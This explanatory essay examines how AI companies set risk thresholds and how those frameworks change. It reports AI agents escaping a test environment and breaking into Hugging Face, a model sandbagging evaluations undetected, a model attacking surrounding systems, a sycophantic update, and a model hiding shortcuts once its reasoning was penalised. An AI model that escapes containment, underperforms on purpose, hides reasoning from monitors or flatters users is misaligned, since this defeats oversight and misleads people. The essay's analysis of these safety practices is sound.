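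Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing ASL-3 protections before it had a model that needed them. It had concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need them, but expected that a model in the near future might. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the protections without having determined whether the model required them. It had some grounds for concern, as evaluators had found that the model might help novices build biological weapons, according to a Time article cited in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

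Under ASL-3, Anthropic added classifiers that scan users' messages and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow range of weapons-related content. It offered rewards to people who found ways around the classifiers. It also protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. If the weights took up one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy them, which would give the security team time to notice.

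These protections were deliberately limited to extended help with weapons. They did not cover single facts, such as the chemical formula of the nerve gas sarin, or other kinds of harm. Anthropic kept the option of removing the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

Because Anthropic had prepared early, it did not have to choose between holding back the finished Opus 4 for months and releasing it without the protections. Thiokol's engineers had no such preparation to rely on the night before Challenger's launch, because nobody had redesigned the joint or set a temperature limit.

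In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organizations to use in securing their own software. Outsiders could partly check this claim. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but found it unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

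The restriction gave defenders a head start of about two months. But it controlled who could use the model, and Anthropic's own break-ins happened during tests that involved no outside users. The earliest happened in January and was still undiscovered when Anthropic decided to restrict the release.

### Which risks qualify

Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gives a capability thresholds only if the risk it creates meets five conditions:

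- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a way in which the capability would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** The harm could be the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** Nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
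- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People would feel the harm at once, or could not feasibly repair it.

The second condition is sensible, because staff can't apply a threshold without a test, but it keeps some grave risks off the list. The clearest example is nuclear weapons, which OpenAI moved to its Research Categories in 2025, partly because much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so the company can't fully study the danger on its own. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse requests for help with such weapons.

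Another research category, "Long-range Autonomy", covers a model carrying out something like a cyberattack without human direction. "Undermining Safeguards" covers deception and sabotage of the company's controls. In the same document, OpenAI warned that a model with both autonomy and strong hacking skills might bypass "sandboxing or monitoring services", which would weaken the company's ability to track all its other risks. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face.

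OpenAI had described this danger in writing and had a partial rule for it. A model at the High level in hacking needed protections against its own misbehavior before large-scale internal deployment, and OpenAI had released its first model at that level in February 2026. But the framework does not clearly state whether a large test run counts as deployment. If staff thought it did not, the rule did not cover the setting where the break-in started.

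Sandbagging on tests is a research category too, although every threshold depends on scores that reflect what the model can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on evaluations without being caught. The company saw this mostly when it instructed the model to evade monitoring, so the result shows that the model can sandbag but not that it does so habitually. The framework already contains a remedy for models with this ability, which is to find a test method that overcomes sandbagging or to assume the highest score the model could plausibly have reached.

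### Persuasion and manipulation

The first version of OpenAI's framework had thresholds for persuasion. At the Critical level, a model could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025 and did not make it a research category either. It explained that persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria, which cover only harms that OpenAI defines as severe, and that many of the remedies, such as labels that show where a picture came from, had to come from society as a whole.

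In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepts that AI persuasion partly needs a response from society, but he finds this argument unconvincing for the most extreme cases, because society could not cope with a model that persuades almost anyone of anything, even with advance warning. He thinks a company has to track such risks "long before they become problems". OpenAI's position is stronger for today's influence campaigns, because their spread depends on accounts, money and audiences that no test of the model can reproduce.

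Nine days after OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework, it released a GPT-4o update that flattered users. Persuasion had been the only category in the framework that dealt with a model's influence on the person talking to it. The old thresholds would probably not have stopped the update, though, because they were about changing people's minds, and GPT-4o mostly encouraged what users already believed.

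Google DeepMind made the opposite decision in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The two companies made their decisions within about five months of each other and had access to much the same research, so a lack of valid measures can't fully explain OpenAI's choice. How each company defined severe harm, and how good it required a test to be, also mattered.

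Harmful manipulation reappeared a year later in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists it as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI published the framework in May 2026 to show how it meets new laws. The framework sets three tiers of capability each for hacking and weapons, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

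### Why biology and hacking came first

No company has published the full discussions behind its list, so the reasons have to come from comparing the risks.

| Risk | Severe by OpenAI's definition | Can OpenAI test for it? | Place in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes, though laboratory studies are slow | Tracked |
| Hacking | Yes | Yes, an attack either works or fails | Tracked |
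| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Only partly, because key knowledge is classified | Research |
| Sandbagging | Indirectly, by hiding other risks | Not yet rigorously | Research |
| Persuasion | No, according to OpenAI | In part, and it had thresholds before | Removed |
| Emotional reliance on a chatbot | Probably not, since it harms people one at a time | Yes, since October 2025 | Never listed |

Biological and nuclear weapons are both catastrophic, and governments have employed specialists in both for decades. The main difference is that an AI company can test for biological risks much more easily, which suggests that ease of testing affects which risks get thresholds. A test is not enough, however. OpenAI can measure emotional reliance, but the harm falls on one user at a time and is not severe enough to qualify under its framework.

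Hacking was the easiest of these risks to start measuring, because programmers already held hacking competitions and published databases of software flaws, and a computer can check whether an attack has worked. When Astra scored 100% on an existing test, OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. A test of emotional reliance would be harder to replace, because clinicians often disagree about which answers are acceptable.

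Outside pressure probably also helped these risks get thresholds before an incident. OpenAI takes advice on its categories from the US government and an industry body, among others, and security agencies have an interest in weapons and cyberattacks. No comparable agency represents people who become dependent on a chatbot. The parents and lawyers who now speak for them mostly became involved after someone had been harmed.

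Six risks at one company are too few to separate these influences reliably, and adding other companies helps less because they don't develop their policies independently. OpenAI based its five conditions partly on Meta's framework, adopted some of its reports in parallel with Anthropic, and drew on a proposal by METR for its governance document. Similar thresholds for biological weapons at several companies may therefore reflect one good idea that spread rather than several separate judgments.

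### Rewriting the rules near the limit

Critics suspect that companies will loosen a threshold just as a model reaches it. The essay on Anthropic's "backpedalling" made this charge when Opus 4 appeared. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* helps explain why the suspicion persists. Companies commonly promise to halt development if a model gains a dangerous capability before the safeguards are ready, but they also commonly promise to update their policies, which lets them rewrite the promise to halt.

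OpenAI's model Astra was a test of one such threshold. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tells the company to halt further development of a model with Critical hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached it. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements but let compliant work continue.

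On August 18, OpenAI said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the framework dated to 2023. On August 28, OpenAI restarted its largest training run. On September 1, it concluded that Astra was Critical under the framework's version 2 thresholds, and on September 3 it released the model.

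Because of the threshold, OpenAI delayed Astra's release and parts of its development, and at first limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests disguised to get past its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the hardest tasks from the July test, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

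It is harder to say whether this was enough. If each of an attacker's attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has further layers of defense behind the refusals, so the real risk is lower. But version 2 doesn't specify a refusal rate or any other result that would make a Critical model safe to release, so the people who judged Astra's safeguards also had to decide how good those safeguards needed to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, praised the new version for covering misbehavior during internal use but warned that, without a required level of assurance, it "isn't much of a commitment".

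OpenAI told reporters that the changes were part of a general tightening of its standards as models grew more capable, not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. Its much-criticized clause about competitors allows it to relax its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces the change publicly, and its own safeguards remain stronger than the rival's. Some of the apparent loosening in 2025 was a change in terminology. The old limit of "medium" applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while "High" now describes a model's capability before safeguards are applied.

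These replies are partly convincing, because nobody in 2023 knew what a model like Astra would look like, and a rule that can never change will eventually be wrong. A revision is more suspicious if it allows the release of a model that the old text would have blocked. OpenAI can argue that the old text would not have blocked Astra, since the company had specified stronger safeguards by September. A skeptic can answer that the framework required a halt first, and OpenAI did not halt before starting on the safeguards.

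The FDA took its limits for diabetes drugs to an outside committee two years before withdrawing those limits, whereas OpenAI revises its framework itself. It is also disputed whether OpenAI still has a team for this work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denies this.

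By late September, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any advanced training run continues. It borrows the safety case, a reasoned argument that a system is safe enough, from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

### What the tests leave out

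Researchers outside the companies have produced many safety tests. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found that 170, or 81%, tested only for known risks with predefined triggers, such as fixed lists of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 tested for new forms of known risks, and only two tested for risks that nobody had anticipated.

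Many of the tests counted in the review cover the same few subjects, including bias and jailbreaks, so other known risks can still have no test even when the total is large.

The scores are also a poor guide to how much harm to expect. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the tests relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less serious harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. Suppose two chatbots get the same test score, each giving a harmful answer to 2% of dangerous requests, and each handles ten million conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 with the first chatbot contains such a request, it will produce about 200 harmful answers. If one in 10,000 does with the second, it will produce about 20.

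One proposal for the dangers that remain is to track "safety debt", a term adapted from "technical debt", which programmers use for shortcuts that someone will have to repair later. A company could list each danger it knows about but has not yet measured or fixed, with the date it was first reported, the person responsible and a deadline for deciding what to do. With such a list at OpenAI, whoever approved the restart on July 7 could have seen an entry from late May 2026 about the agents' message board.

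Such a list could grow until nobody read it, and it would give plaintiffs a dated record of what the company knew. Because of Meta's experience in court, many lawyers would advise against keeping one. The lists would work best if regulators required them from every company, or if courts treated having no list as worse than having an embarrassing one.

A good measurement can become less reliable once a company trains a model against it. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cautioned that the fall did not mean the model was taking fewer shortcuts, and gives this as an example of why it does not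 penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

The same caution applies to some of Astra's results. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of this difference may reflect better behavior, since Astra also did better in tests of its actions, but some could arise because its written reasoning reveals less for monitors to flag.

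### What companies must measure by law

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, specifies four such risks: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize the results when they release a new model.

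Neither law sets a maximum score. The laws let regulators check a company's framework, but companies choose most of their own tests and decide what level of risk is acceptable. The European code led OpenAI to put manipulation back on its list, but without a threshold.

The definitions also leave out many of the harms that users have suffered. Under OpenAI's summary of its legal duties, systemic risks include those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage "arising from a single incident". Mental health crises in thousands of separate conversations would not fit that description. None of the four categories mentions sycophancy or emotional reliance.

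The federal commitments in the United States are newer and voluntary. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have promised the White House that they will form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The promises cover who will do the checking but don't specify which dangers they must measure. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.
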